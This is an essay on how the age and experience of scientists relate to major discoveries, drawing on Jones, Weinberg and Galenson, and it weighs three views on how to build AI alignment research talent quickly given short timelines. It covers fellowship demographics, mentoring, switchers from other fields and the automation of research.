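# Age, experience and scientific discovery: what they imply for building alignment talent quickly

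## When scientists make major contributions, and who does alignment research now

Psychologists have studied how age relates to scientific achievement since at least the mid-twentieth century, and economists took up the question later. Their main finding is that scientists most often make their major contributions in their late thirties or forties. Great work before the mid-twenties is rare, and the decline after the peak is slow.

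Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and policy. The alignment field is small and has grown fast. Many of its members are early-career researchers, meaning they have roughly five years or less of research experience, whatever their age.

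Some people in the field also have short timelines, meaning they expect AI that can do most intellectual work within a few years. If they are right, such AI will arrive before a 27-year-old who starts now reaches the age at which scientists have usually done their best work. Much of the alignment work will then not get done in time unless young researchers do important work early or more experienced people move into the field. How worrying this is depends partly on what the age figures measure, which is easy to get wrong, and partly on who does alignment research today, though these researchers are surprisingly hard to count.

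### How researchers date a discovery

Studies of age and discovery usually start from a list of achievements that others have already judged major, such as Nobel Prizes or the entries in a reference work. Researchers then find out when each person did the work, rather than using the year of the award, because prize committees often wait a long time to honour a result.

In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones used two such lists: the 547 winners of the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics between 1901 and 2003, and 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology. The inventors included Frank Whittle, who invented a jet engine, and Virginia Apgar, who devised the health score for newborns. Jones took the year of each invention from the almanacs and the year of each laureate's key research from biographies. Three-quarters of the laureates had a single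 such year. When a prize covered several contributions, he used the middle year, though using the first or last hardly changed the results.

Of all these achievements, 42% came when people were in their thirties, 30% in their forties and about 14% after the age of 50. About 14% came before the age of 30, half of them at 26 or younger. Nobody on either list had a great achievement before 19. Only 7% of the people appear on both lists, yet the two age distributions are almost the same, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of how Nobel committees choose winners.

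Paul Dirac, who did major work at 26, and Einstein are outliers on Jones's lists for how young they were. Yet physicists have long believed that major contributions come early. Dirac wrote a verse saying, in effect, that a physicist past thirty is better off dead, and Jones notes that Einstein and John von Neumann shared the sentiment.

The psychologists Harvey Lehman, in the 1950s, and Dean Keith Simonton, from the 1980s, had already found the same general pattern. Scientists produce almost no original work during an initial period of full-time training. Their output then climbs steeply through their twenties and thirties, peaks in their late thirties or early forties, and declines slowly. These ages also rose gradually during the twentieth century. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2016), an organisation that brings laureates together with young scientists, reported that recent laureates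 had done their prizewinning research at an average age of 48.

An average age of 48 is consistent with a peak near 40 because late discoveries pull the average above the peak. The average also rises when a profession has more older members, which is the main reason these figures are hard to interpret.

### Why the age of discoverers is not the chance of discovery

All the percentages above describe people who succeeded. A funder who must choose between a 27-year-old and a 40-year-old wants to know something else, namely how likely each of them is to succeed. Jones wrote down how the two are related. Suppose that a major discovery has just appeared. The probability that its maker is of age $a$ is

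$$\Pr(a)=\frac{p_a\,\bar{x}_a}{\sum_{b}p_b\,\bar{x}_b}$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of the population who are that age, and $\bar{x}_a$ is their average "innovation potential", Jones's term for how strongly people of that age tend to produce such work. The denominator sums over all ages so that the probabilities add up to one. A list of laureates supplies only the left-hand side, so if forty-year-olds make many of the discoveries, we can't tell from the list whether they are good at discovery or there are just a lot of them.

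Suppose two fields each have 500 researchers, and in both, a researcher in her forties is three times as likely as one in her twenties to make a major discovery in a given year. If the first field has 100 people in their twenties and 400 in their forties, the younger group makes about 8% of its discoveries. If the second has 400 in their twenties and 100 in their forties, the younger group makes about 57%. An observer of the second field might well conclude that younger researchers are more likely to make major discoveries, but the younger group makes more of them only because it is larger.

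The important measure for planning is life-cycle productivity, $\bar{x}_a$ traced across all ages, which is how likely a researcher is to produce important work at each age after allowing for how many researchers are that age. To estimate it, Jones narrowed his lists to Americans, for whom census records give the age make-up of the population, and looked for the curve that best fitted the observed ages. The results were similar whether he used the ages of the whole population, of people in work, or of scientists and engineers. For the year 2000 the curve peaks at nearly 40, so the number of researchers at each age does not alone explain the hump.

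The corrected curve still shows only relative chances at different ages, because multiplying every $\bar{x}_a$ by ten would leave the formula's probabilities unchanged. The data can therefore show that a 40-year-old is more likely than a 27-year-old to make a great discovery, but not how likely either is to do so. The chance of Nobel-level work is tiny for nearly everyone at any age.

The left side of the curve needs even more careful interpretation. Jones models $\bar{x}_a$ as the share of people who have finished their training and begun active research by age $a$, multiplied by the average strength of those researchers at that age. He estimates that in 2000 people began active research at about 31 on average. If he is right, the curve is low at 25 mainly because most future innovators are still learning, and a person who finished training at 25 might do as well as a colleague of 38.

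That would be very good news for a field that needs researchers quickly, but Jones's model only assumes it. The model treats trained people as close to full strength at 30 and lets that strength fade only later in life. If researchers in fact keep improving for ten years after they start, because they learn which problems are worth attacking and which ideas will fail, the model can represent that improvement only as a later starting date. The curve alone therefore cannot separate two explanations for why great work is rare at 27. People of that age may still be acquiring knowledge that a good course could deliver faster, or they may lack experience that only years of research supply. Much of the disagreement about building alignment talent is over which explanation is right.

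### How far ages differ within one field

The peak near forty is an average across very different careers. Theorists make their major breakthroughs 4.4 years earlier on average, according to a study by Jones and the economist Bruce Weinberg, reported by Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. That gap is modest, as are the differences between disciplines, most of which peak between the mid-thirties and the early forties.

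Weinberg and Galenson (2019), in *Creative Careers*, found a far larger age gap within a single discipline when they sorted people by how they work. In their scheme, conceptual innovators such as Einstein pose precise problems, reason deductively from abstract principles, and often reach their results suddenly. Experimental innovators such as Darwin work inductively, by trial and error, and build up evidence until a generalisation emerges. They argue that conceptual innovators make their major contributions earlier because radical conceptual work requires seeing past a field's conventions, which gets harder as habits of thought set in, while experimental work improves with time because it draws on accumulated evidence.

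They tested this on Nobel laureates in economics born in or before 1926 who published mainly in English. They dated each laureate's best work to the year whose publications drew the most citations between 1980 and 1999, then counted markers of each approach in up to 19 pages of that work. Equations, formal assumptions and proofs, or a mathematical appendix moved a laureate towards the conceptual end of the scale, while mentions of particular places, periods, industries or commodities counted towards the experimental end.

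The chance of publishing their single best work peaked at age 25 for the most conceptual laureate and in the mid-fifties for the most experimental one. A second method, which looked at every year in which a laureate's citations rose far above their own average, gave peaks of about 29 and 57, a similar gap of close to thirty years, according to Ohio State News' *Creativity is not just for the young, study finds*.

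Those are the two ends of a fitted relationship, and most laureates fall between them. The sample is small and extremely select, and it comes from economics, where the amount of mathematics in the work makes laureates unusually easy to sort. Still, a gap of that size is hard to dismiss. Weinberg and Galenson mention that Harvard president Lawrence Summers vetoed tenure offers to two 54-year-old scholars out of concern about "extinct volcanoes". The most experimental economists in their sample were at about their peak at that age.

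Economists also tend to remain either conceptual or experimental, so one who peaks at 25 with conceptual work does not usually peak again at 55 by patiently gathering evidence. Most laureates had more than one highly cited peak, with an average of 14.9 years between the first and last. Over that time, their work moved only about 9 points towards the experimental end of a scale with a range of 201.

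Empirical alignment research consists largely of running experiments on AI models, but that doesn't make it "experimental" in Weinberg and Galenson's sense, which describes work that favours older researchers. They class a person who mainly tests hypotheses formulated in advance as a conceptual empiricist. Plenty of alignment papers do this: the researchers suspect that a model will behave in a certain way, build a situation to bring the behaviour out, and measure it. Such work may be nearer the early-peaking end of the scale. A researcher who spends years watching how many generations of models fail, and slowly forms a general account of why, would be at the other end. We can only guess where most of the field falls on this scale, and the answer makes a large difference to how far a curve drawn from Nobel laureates applies.

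### Who does alignment research

Roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022, and around 500 more worked on governance, policy and advocacy. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment and includes work such as defending models against attack. These totals cover the staff of known safety organisations but leave out academics who do similar work under another label, so the true number is probably higher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, which is the right order of magnitude for the core of the field.

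AI safety research has grown rapidly. In 2019, the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 9 papers on the subject, or 0.3% of the total. In 2026, two of those conferences accepted 999, or 8.3%. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the border between safety and neighbouring topics is fuzzy. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Most people now publishing on AI safety are therefore outside the groups whose ages and backgrounds anyone has surveyed.

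The most recent figures on people who enter the field through dedicated organisations come from MATS, one of the largest AI safety fellowships. These are training programmes in which newcomers do research under a mentor for some months. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, described its intake in January 2026 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The median fellow is 27. The youngest are 18, since MATS does not take minors, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. About 20% do not yet have a bachelor's degree, and about 15% already have a PhD.

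Kidd was quoting from memory, and his figures cover people entering the field, not the mentors who supervise them or the senior staff of AI companies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey of people who had been through the programme, found that the highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40% and a PhD for 20%. We can conclude little from the drop from 20% to 15% with doctorates, because the 20% covers alumni who chose to answer and the 15% covers current fellows.

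The software company AE Studio ran a wider survey of alignment researchers in spring 2024, two and a half years ago, and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported about 125 responses. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. However, 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

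AE Studio recruited nearly all of these people through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment discussion takes place. This method reaches people who read the forum and have 15 minutes to spare, so it probably under-represents busy senior researchers at the large companies and academics who don't use the site. Still, the sample included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 125 replies is a respectable number from a community of several hundred. The survey is decent evidence that the part of the field centred on the forum was young in 2024, but weak evidence about the whole field in late 2026.

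Short experience is partly a result of rapid growth. If a workforce doubles in three years, at least half of its members have been in it for three years or less, however old they are. Some teams have grown much faster. Kidd estimated that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, was doubling. Late in 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented junior entrants and too few senior people to supervise them.

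Age, research experience and years in a field are different things. Studies of scientific careers often use academic age, the number of years since a researcher's first publication. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026), a study of how scientists benefit from using AI, counts authors as early-career up to an academic age of 5, mid-career from 6 to 17 and senior from 18 to 50. A physicist who first published at 25 and moves into alignment at 45 has an academic age of 20 but no years in alignment. She is a switcher, an experienced researcher from another field, but a survey that records only years in alignment would group her with an undergraduate. The MATS figures on degrees are a rough stand-in for academic age. About 15% of fellows hold doctorates, so most have probably published little or nothing before they arrive and are new to research as well as to alignment.

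Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd, observed that the examples of Chris Olah and Neel Nanda may lead people to think alignment is a young person's game. Both are well-known researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks, and both entered the field very young and helped define it. Kidd called them prodigies. Jones's formula gives another reason not to generalize from them. In a workforce made up mostly of people under 30, most of the notable results will come from people under 30 unless older researchers are many times as productive, so the successes of young researchers are weak evidence about whether youth helps. The shortage of celebrated alignment researchers in their fifties is equally weak evidence that older people do badly at it, because few have tried.

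On Jones's curve for the year 2000, the median MATS fellow of January 2026 would reach their peak around the end of the 2030s. That is far too late for someone with short timelines, unless alignment researchers peak earlier than laureates do or enough researchers already near forty can be persuaded to switch to alignment.

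## Three views on how to build alignment talent quickly

People who expect advanced AI soon disagree about where its alignment researchers should come from. Some would rely on the young, because alignment is too new for anyone to have much of a head start. Others think the field has plenty of newcomers but too few experienced people, so they would focus on keeping and recruiting senior researchers. Still others would spread expertise across teams, managers and AI systems, so that no single person needs all of it. Most people hold more than one of these views, and some are cited below in support of all three.

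### Relying on the young

Neel Nanda is a common example of how fast a newcomer can rise. He leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain why AI models behave as they do by examining their internals. When the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him, he was 26, had no degree beyond a bachelor's and had worked in the area for about four years. He had already supervised about 50 junior researchers.

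Nanda attributed most of this to luck and timing. He started when the area was exciting but tiny, and he said that in a fast-growing field a newcomer can "become one of the most experienced people extremely fast", for reasons that have little to do with ability. He took over his team because its previous lead stepped down a few months after he joined. He also joked that the most important thing he did was to avoid wasting five years on a PhD.

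This is good evidence that young people can become leading researchers in a new field, but weaker evidence that they know enough when they do. Someone with four years' experience may know more about a subject than almost anyone else and still know less than the work requires.

Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, set out a timetable for learners who know basic Python and some machine learning. The learner spends at most a month on the basics, which include writing a small language model from scratch and practising a few standard techniques. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, the learner works in sprints of a week or two and drops the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks promising.

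Nanda orders the skills by how soon a learner finds out whether they got something right. A programmer usually knows within minutes or hours whether the code works. Learning whether an experiment was well designed can take days or weeks, and whether a whole project was a good idea can take months. He therefore tells beginners to start with the skills that give the fastest feedback and not to worry yet about choosing good problems. He reports that even people new to the area can often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months under his supervision at MATS, the fellowship programme. But he also calls interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material, cheap experiments and quick results. The timetable may not apply to more theoretical parts of alignment.

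Newcomers also have little to unlearn, and some of what veterans know has already lost its value. Nanda describes lines of research that become popular for a year or so, then run into their limits and lose their following. He used to be excited about reverse-engineering entire models and now thinks that hope is basically doomed. Experience with abandoned methods gives veterans less of a lead than experience in a settled science would. However, Nanda mentions these fads to warn newcomers, who often pick up an old line of work from the literature without realising that the field has moved on. Knowledge of what has already failed is a large part of what experienced people offer.

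In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives another reason to reach people early. If you persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem, you nearly double your lifetime contribution. Young people also seem fairly easy to persuade. In 2023 the funder surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and a quarter named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers. Nanda first came across these ideas at 14, through Harry Potter fan fiction. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard, met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, and took time off from his degree to work at Redwood Research, an alignment organisation.

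The survey had an ad hoc sample, and the funder was asking partly about programmes it had paid for. It also measured what draws people in, which is weak evidence of how soon they do important work. That timing matters because the multiplier is based on a whole career. If only five years remain and a recruit takes two to become useful, the recruit contributes three years of work, and whoever persuaded and trained them has used some of their own time too.

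### Whether to back teenagers

In *Young Scientists*, an older forum post, a researcher who worked on aligning language models guessed that someone aged 14 to 18 could do quite a lot of the job. The work was largely finding out how models misbehave, building datasets to measure the misbehaviour and testing possible fixes. The researcher thought this took decent programming skills, access to a model, and a few techniques for training it further, prompting it and collecting human ratings of its output. A person would not need to understand the mathematics of training in depth, just as most programmers never learn the low-level code their programs are turned into. Image classification had already gone from difficult research to drag-and-drop tools that anyone could use.

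The researcher thought that only a small minority of teenagers could do this, as with adults. The main obstacle was matching them with mentors, and the researcher was willing to give one young scientist five to ten hours a week.

One reader asked what experience of teaching teenagers supported the claim. Another offered the example of Laura Deming, who went to MIT at 14 and was raising an investment fund at 18. One prodigy doesn't show that a mentor could find enough such people to matter. Someone who had mentored about five undergraduates over four years gave a more useful reply. The students' output varied enormously, which the mentor attributed mostly to family, friends and how much time they had to concentrate. If so, money and a quiet place to work might help some young people a great deal.

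The post is out of date in one respect. The researcher wrote it when beginners still practised on GPT-2, and AI now does well at nearly everything on its list of required skills. A capable 16-year-old can probably do more than before, but so can the AI that a supervisor could use instead.

Others in the field would go beyond mentoring and give grants to unproven 18-year-olds with few questions asked. They argue that able people are often sharper and more driven at 18 than at 25, but can't get grants at that age because they have nothing to show. They say that by 35 these people will have strong CVs but be less sharp, and advanced AI will already have arrived. Some also think that large organisations stifle original work, so a grant to an individual would achieve more than a salary.

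Sceptics reply that funders have already paid many newcomers to retrain or change careers, and that no field-changing research has come of it. They would keep some grants for beginners but set a higher standard, partly because easy grants attract people who mainly want the money. Defenders say this was a poor test of the idea. They would fund a promising person for at least two years and demand little output at first, while an established researcher checked in occasionally to judge how the person's thinking was developing. They would also value a sharp criticism of existing work as highly as a new proposal. This is a better plan than handing out money freely, but it now depends on experienced researchers to choose the young people and follow their progress.

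The two sides also disagree about the ages themselves. People who think 18 is too young point out that Newton was 24 when he invented calculus and Einstein was 26 in his great year, 1905. The other side replies that Einstein began studying physics at 17 or 18, so anyone who wants the discovery at 26 must fund the earlier years too. That is fair, but even an advocate of very early funding does not expect it to produce results in under four years, which is a serious concession for anyone with short timelines. We can also learn little from lists of famous names unless we know how many people of the same age tried and failed, as Jones's formula showed.

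### Treating experience as the scarce input

The case for concentrating on senior people rests first on the large number of juniors entering the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Many of them will want jobs, and most will need guidance. The review recommends that any new training programmes aim at more senior people or at gaps that existing programmes leave.

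The shortage of supervisors that MATS heard about in its interviews also perpetuates itself. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people well, so organisations short of mentors hire people who can already work alone and turn away juniors who might have become good with help. Those juniors then never become supervisors themselves.

These organisations most want research judgement, often called research taste, which is skill in choosing problems, designing tests and seeing early which ideas will fail. Nanda agrees that it develops slowly. Even a diligent researcher gets only a few lessons a year if it takes months to learn whether a project was a good idea. Nanda also warns in his guide that novices often become confident in their own ideas well before they learn to recognise bad ones. Good mentors speed up this learning a lot, but the field is short of them.

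Some of the missing experience exists outside alignment. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that AI companies value the ability to work in a huge codebase written by hundreds of people, and that this is hard to learn outside such a company. Companies need this skill when they put a safety technique into a product, because the engineers must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, companies mostly give this work to engineers they already employ. A 45-year-old software engineer may therefore be closer to doing useful safety work than a brilliant student, at least in this kind of job.

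*Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, a post inviting funding applications, gives examples of programmes for such people. One would take technologists with a PhD or at least five years' experience and place them in think tanks to work on AI policy. Another would help experienced cybersecurity professionals move into protecting AI systems. The problem may be even worse outside research. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* suggests that the field has plenty of motivated juniors for operations, management and policy work, but too few professionals with the judgement that comes from years in those jobs.

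But a funder may not be able to buy experience from other fields so easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s, wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that you cannot pay $5 million each to proven geniuses from other fields and expect great alignment work. He argued that geniuses are easiest to identify in fields where good and bad results are quick to tell apart, and that they may do much worse without that feedback. They would probably not know where the real difficulties lie or be able to tell good alignment work from bad, and neither would the people paying them. Yudkowsky had somewhat more hope for large rewards that funders promise in advance and pay only after someone has produced good work.

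Yudkowsky also described how a field usually gets its veterans. A young scientist optimistically takes on a hard problem, ignores the warnings of older colleagues, fails repeatedly and becomes a cynical veteran. He thinks alignment cannot rely on this process, because the first major failure might kill everyone before anyone learns from it.

Yudkowsky therefore believes that good judgement is very scarce, but he doesn't believe that senior people from elsewhere have it. He concedes that very talented people have better odds than "a random bloke off the street", especially if they are still in their twenties, interested and well read. He admits that he doesn't know how to train this ability. So his argument counts about as much against hiring eminent professors as against relying on enthusiastic students.

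Yudkowsky wants people who can find the flaws in a plan for controlling AI much more capable than humans, when nobody can run the decisive experiment in advance. But a physicist who moves into testing today's models can often see within days whether an experiment worked. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that physicist's choice of problem, but it applies much less to the daily work.

### Dividing expertise among people and machines

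In practice, different people can choose the question, run the experiments and manage the project. Both cases above leave out this division of work and require a researcher to know how to do everything.

MATS sorts the people organisations want into three types. "Iterators" quickly carry out experiments on an established research programme, "Connectors" create new programmes, and "Amplifiers" manage projects and help other people's research move faster. Organisations currently want Iterators most, but a majority of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. A 24-year-old might become a good Iterator within months, while someone who has run complicated projects elsewhere for twenty years might become an Amplifier without training as an alignment researcher.

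*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* supports that last possibility, noting that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes a fellowship stream built partly on the same idea. Some of its fellows, called Amplifiers, join the research operations staff of Resolution, an organisation with an alignment research team, and help that team grow. Other fellows might look for experienced operators or people who know the computing industry. If this works, the field can use senior people from many more professions, because they would not first have to learn to do alignment research.

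Mentors can also share their judgement a little at a time. Nanda advises beginners to rely on a mentor's judgement until they develop their own, letting the mentor suggest a problem and tell them when to give up on it. When he began supervising, he was surprised how much difference a weekly meeting made. He now believes he has far more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better than by working alone.

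He doesn't think every mentor has to be eminent, either. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who joined his team within the last six months can often give a newcomer quite good guidance, and is much more likely to have time. A recent hire can explain a technique or find a bug, leaving the senior researcher free for decisions that need long experience. How much this relieves the shortage depends on how much time supervisors spend on each kind of work.

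AI might take over some of this teaching and much of the work. In 2025 Nanda thought language models performed at about the level of a junior in many fields, so they were most useful to people below that level. He advised learners to ask a model to set them exercises on a paper and point out what they had misunderstood. Models have become much stronger since then.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Demitri Africa expects AI to first take over the parts of alignment research where people can specify the task clearly, check the result easily and get feedback quickly. Running a standard set of tests on a new model is easy to specify and check. Designing a new test for whether a model flatters its users is harder, and turning a vague worry about deceptive AI into a question precise enough that a test would measure the right thing is harder still. Africa expects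 the last part AI takes over to be choosing what the whole field should work on.

In March 2026, Africa predicted that AI would do nearly all the well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but he did not expect it to replace human judgement about questions and research directions within 18 months. If that is right, each person with good judgement becomes more valuable, because AI can carry out more of their ideas. He would therefore stop funding people mainly to run experiments and instead fund researchers with good judgement and tools that help each of them do more. He was less sure how many such researchers to hire. He also thought AI might be able to exercise judgement by searching through many options, in which case it might acquire that ability suddenly.

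Nanda and Africa both want AI to supply some of the expertise, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions about young people. Nanda thinks a beginner with a good model and a mentor can contribute sooner. Africa's view implies that the model does what the beginner would have done, so the field needs fewer beginners. The people MATS interviewed leaned towards Africa's view. They said that senior engineers notice when AI has written bad code, whereas junior ones often accept it. Perhaps Nanda was right about 2025 and Africa will be right about 2027. But if beginners acquire judgement mainly by running experiments, handing the experiments to AI would also remove the usual way of training the people Africa wants to fund. That might be acceptable if only two or three years are left, but it would be a bad mistake if there are fifteen.

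### Where the views fit together and where they compete

Much of the disagreement comes from people talking about different kinds of work. Nanda says beginners can publish within months, but that judgement takes much longer to develop. Both can be true because a beginner can do a good experiment on a problem somebody else chose. Likewise, a field could train many young people and still be short of researchers who know what to work on.

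The career of Marius Hobbhahn shows how the approaches can support each other. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he prepared for alignment with a master's degree and part of a PhD in machine learning, then paused the PhD and joined MATS in early 2023. MATS gave him time to develop a research programme, a supportive mentor in Evan Hubinger, and fellow participants who joined him in founding Apollo Research. Apollo soon attracted more good candidates than it could hire. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post from Apollo's early days, estimated that its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. So a fellowship for newcomers helped produce a leader who then created jobs for others. However, he already had several years of technical training, and most fellows will not found an organisation.

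The career advice organization 80,000 Hours says in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the field needs more people across the board, and that the best performers are considerably more productive than their peers. This difference in productivity is a reason to search widely, including among the very young, because the field loses a lot when it misses one exceptional person. It is just as good a reason to keep the exceptional people the field already has and to protect their time.

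Acting on one view leaves less of experienced researchers' time for the others. A researcher who spends an afternoon with a fellow has to put off their own research. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker thinks that many of the people now joining large safety organisations would do more good by starting programmes that bring others in. Someone worried about the shortage of supervisors might object that each founder is one fewer potential supervisor, and that each new programme adds people who need supervising. Funders face a similar choice when the same money could support several students or one senior researcher.

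How to choose depends on several questions of fact:

- Did the age of major discoveries rise because scientists have more to learn, or for some other reason?
- In a new field, how much sooner do beginners and switchers reach the research frontier, where they know enough to add something new?
- Does being young help people to do better work, or only different work?
- How much of what a researcher needs can a few months of training provide?
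- How many newcomers can one experienced researcher supervise before the work suffers?
- Do AI tools help beginners catch up with experts, or do they put the experts further ahead?
- If advanced AI is only a few years away, how long can someone train before the delay costs more than the training adds?

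## Why the age of major discoveries rose

Scientists and inventors made their great achievements at later and later ages during the twentieth century. One possible reason is that they started later because they had more to learn, in which case newcomers to alignment may face much the same delay. Another is that universities and funders kept them waiting for degrees, jobs and grants, a delay that a young field can choose not to impose.

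### How far the age rose

Jones fitted a straight line to the ages at which his Nobel laureates and great inventors made their achievements, by year of achievement. The average age rose by 5.8 years per century for the laureates and 4.9 for the inventors. When he compared only people from the same field and country, the rise was about 8 years per century for both groups. The first estimates were lower because great work shifted over the century towards fields and countries where discoverers tend to be young.

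The change was larger still in some sciences. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, dated the prizewinning work of 525 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. The average age at which physicists did this work rose from 37 before 1905 to 50 after 1985. It rose from 36 to 46 in chemistry and from 38 to 45 in medicine. People under 30 did about a fifth of the prizewinning work in the early years and almost none by the end of the century. Individuals still differed a great deal, and changes over time explained only about 12% of the variation in age. Differences between fields explained a fifth as much.

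### Separating an older workforce from a later start

The average age of discovery can rise because the workforce gets older, even if researchers' chances of making a discovery at each age stay the same. Suppose that researchers aged 30 and 45 are equally likely to make a major discovery in a given year, and that those aged 60 are half as likely. In a field with 50 researchers aged 30, 30 aged 45 and 20 aged 60, the average age of discovery is about 38. If the field ages until it has 30 researchers aged 30, 40 aged 45 and 30 aged 60, the average rises to about 42.

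Jones therefore needed to estimate how much of the rise came from the age of the workforce and how much from a change in life-cycle productivity. His formula weights each age group's average potential, $\bar{x}_a$, by its share of the population, which he took from the census. To model the potential, he multiplied two S-shaped curves, known as logistic curves:

$$\bar{x}_a=L_1(a)\,L_2(a)$$

$$L_1(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-\mu)/\omega}}\qquad L_2(a)=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-\theta)/\rho}}$$

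$L_1$ is the share of people who have begun active research by age $a$. It reaches one half at $\mu$, the average age at which careers start, and $\omega$ sets how widely the starting ages vary. $L_2$ is the strength of researchers who have finished training. It falls to one half at age $\theta$, and $\rho$ sets how gradual the fall is.

He let $\mu$ and $\theta$ change steadily over the century and looked for the values that best fit the ages of 294 American-born laureates and inventors. $\mu$ would rise if people were starting later, and $\theta$ would rise if better health was keeping them productive for longer or if experience had become more valuable.

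Only $\mu$, the average age at which an active career starts, changed much, rising from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000. The peak moved from about 30 to nearly 40. On these estimates, about four in five future innovators had started active research by age 27 in 1900, but only about one in eight had in 2000. Because $\theta$ barely changed, the years lost at the start of a career were not made up at the end. Jones calculates that lifetime innovation potential fell by about 30%, other things being equal.

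The eight-year delay is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about three years, and it drops to 5.3 years when he includes discoverers from every country. In versions of the model that also let $\omega$ and $\rho$ change, the late-career decline came one to three years later by the end of the century. That shift has standard errors of three to seven years, so it is much less well supported than the delay at the start, though a modest gain late in life remains possible.

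The average age of discovery among the American innovators also rose by about eight years, which is a different measure from the eight-year delay in starting. When Jones held the age structure of the population at its 1950 level and let productivity change, the average age rose by about five years. When he held productivity fixed and let the population age, it rose by about three. So roughly 60% of the rise came from changes in productivity and 40% from population aging. Much of the aging effect came in the first two-thirds of the century, because the baby boomers later made the workforce younger for a while.

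The pattern also counts against some simpler explanations. The inventors' almanacs, which just list advances year by year, show much the same trend as the Nobel data, so the rise probably isn't due to Nobel committees coming to favour lifetime achievement. Jones also finds little sign that older people became more productive, as they should have if science had shifted towards the patient, evidence-gathering work that Weinberg and Galenson call experimental. Any good explanation has to account for why people now start later.

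### What the extra years of training were for

Education is the most obvious possible explanation. Among economists who later won the Nobel Prize, 32% of those who finished their highest degree before 1950 did so by the age of 25, compared with 7% of those who finished afterwards. The average age at which laureates finished their highest degree, nearly always a doctorate, rose by about four years per century, which could account for about half of the delay in starting. Jones suggests that postdoctoral posts (temporary research jobs after a PhD) and more learning on the job could account for some of the rest.

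Among individual laureates, the link between graduation age and age at discovery is weaker than this might suggest. Jones and Weinberg found that laureates who finished their degree one year later made their great achievement only about 0.3 years later on average, after adjusting for whether the work was theoretical. If graduating later caused the delay, a four-year rise in graduation age would delay discovery by little more than a year. But they did not establish that it did. People who graduate early may be unusually able, and a comparison between individuals may miss a change that affected everyone.

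Jones used the world wars as a natural experiment, because they interrupted some people's training at a time those people did not choose. He identified future laureates who had finished an undergraduate degree but not a graduate one when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. They should resemble laureates who reached the same stage in peacetime, since everyone is between degrees at some point.

Each world war delayed doctorates by about two years for laureates who were between degrees when it began. In the Second World War group, great achievements also came 2.3 to 2.7 years later than those of comparable laureates. The First World War group had almost no delay in achievement, but it included only 10 laureates, compared with 66 in the Second. People who were aged 20 to 25 during either war were also substantially less likely to produce great work at 25 to 30, even though the war was over.

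So future laureates went back and completed the training they had missed, which delayed their discoveries. This makes it hard to believe that brilliant people reach their full ability at a fixed age regardless of what they have been doing. Jones concludes that training is important preparation for innovation, and he is probably right.

But the experiment doesn't show why they went back. A chemist who returned to university in 1945 may have needed to learn more chemistry, or may only have needed a doctorate to get a laboratory. Either would delay the discovery by about the length of the interruption. For alignment, this is the most important gap in the evidence, because a field can drop a degree requirement far more easily than it can do without knowledge.

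### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, proposed a theory of why training grew longer. Suppose a scientist must understand A, B and C before working on D. Once someone solves D, the next generation must learn D as well before going further. People can respond by training for longer, or by learning a narrower part of the subject and relying on colleagues for the rest.

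Jones's example of the second response is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones expresses the choice in a short equation:

$$E=bD\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{E}{b}$$

$E$ is training time, $b$ is how broad an area the person learns, and $D$ is the distance to the research frontier. Nobody can measure $D$ directly, but we can estimate whether it is growing from changes in $E$ and $b$. If people train for longer and still know a narrower area, the frontier has probably moved further away. People might also spend extra years in education just to collect credentials or wait for a job, but then they would have no obvious reason to finish with narrower knowledge.

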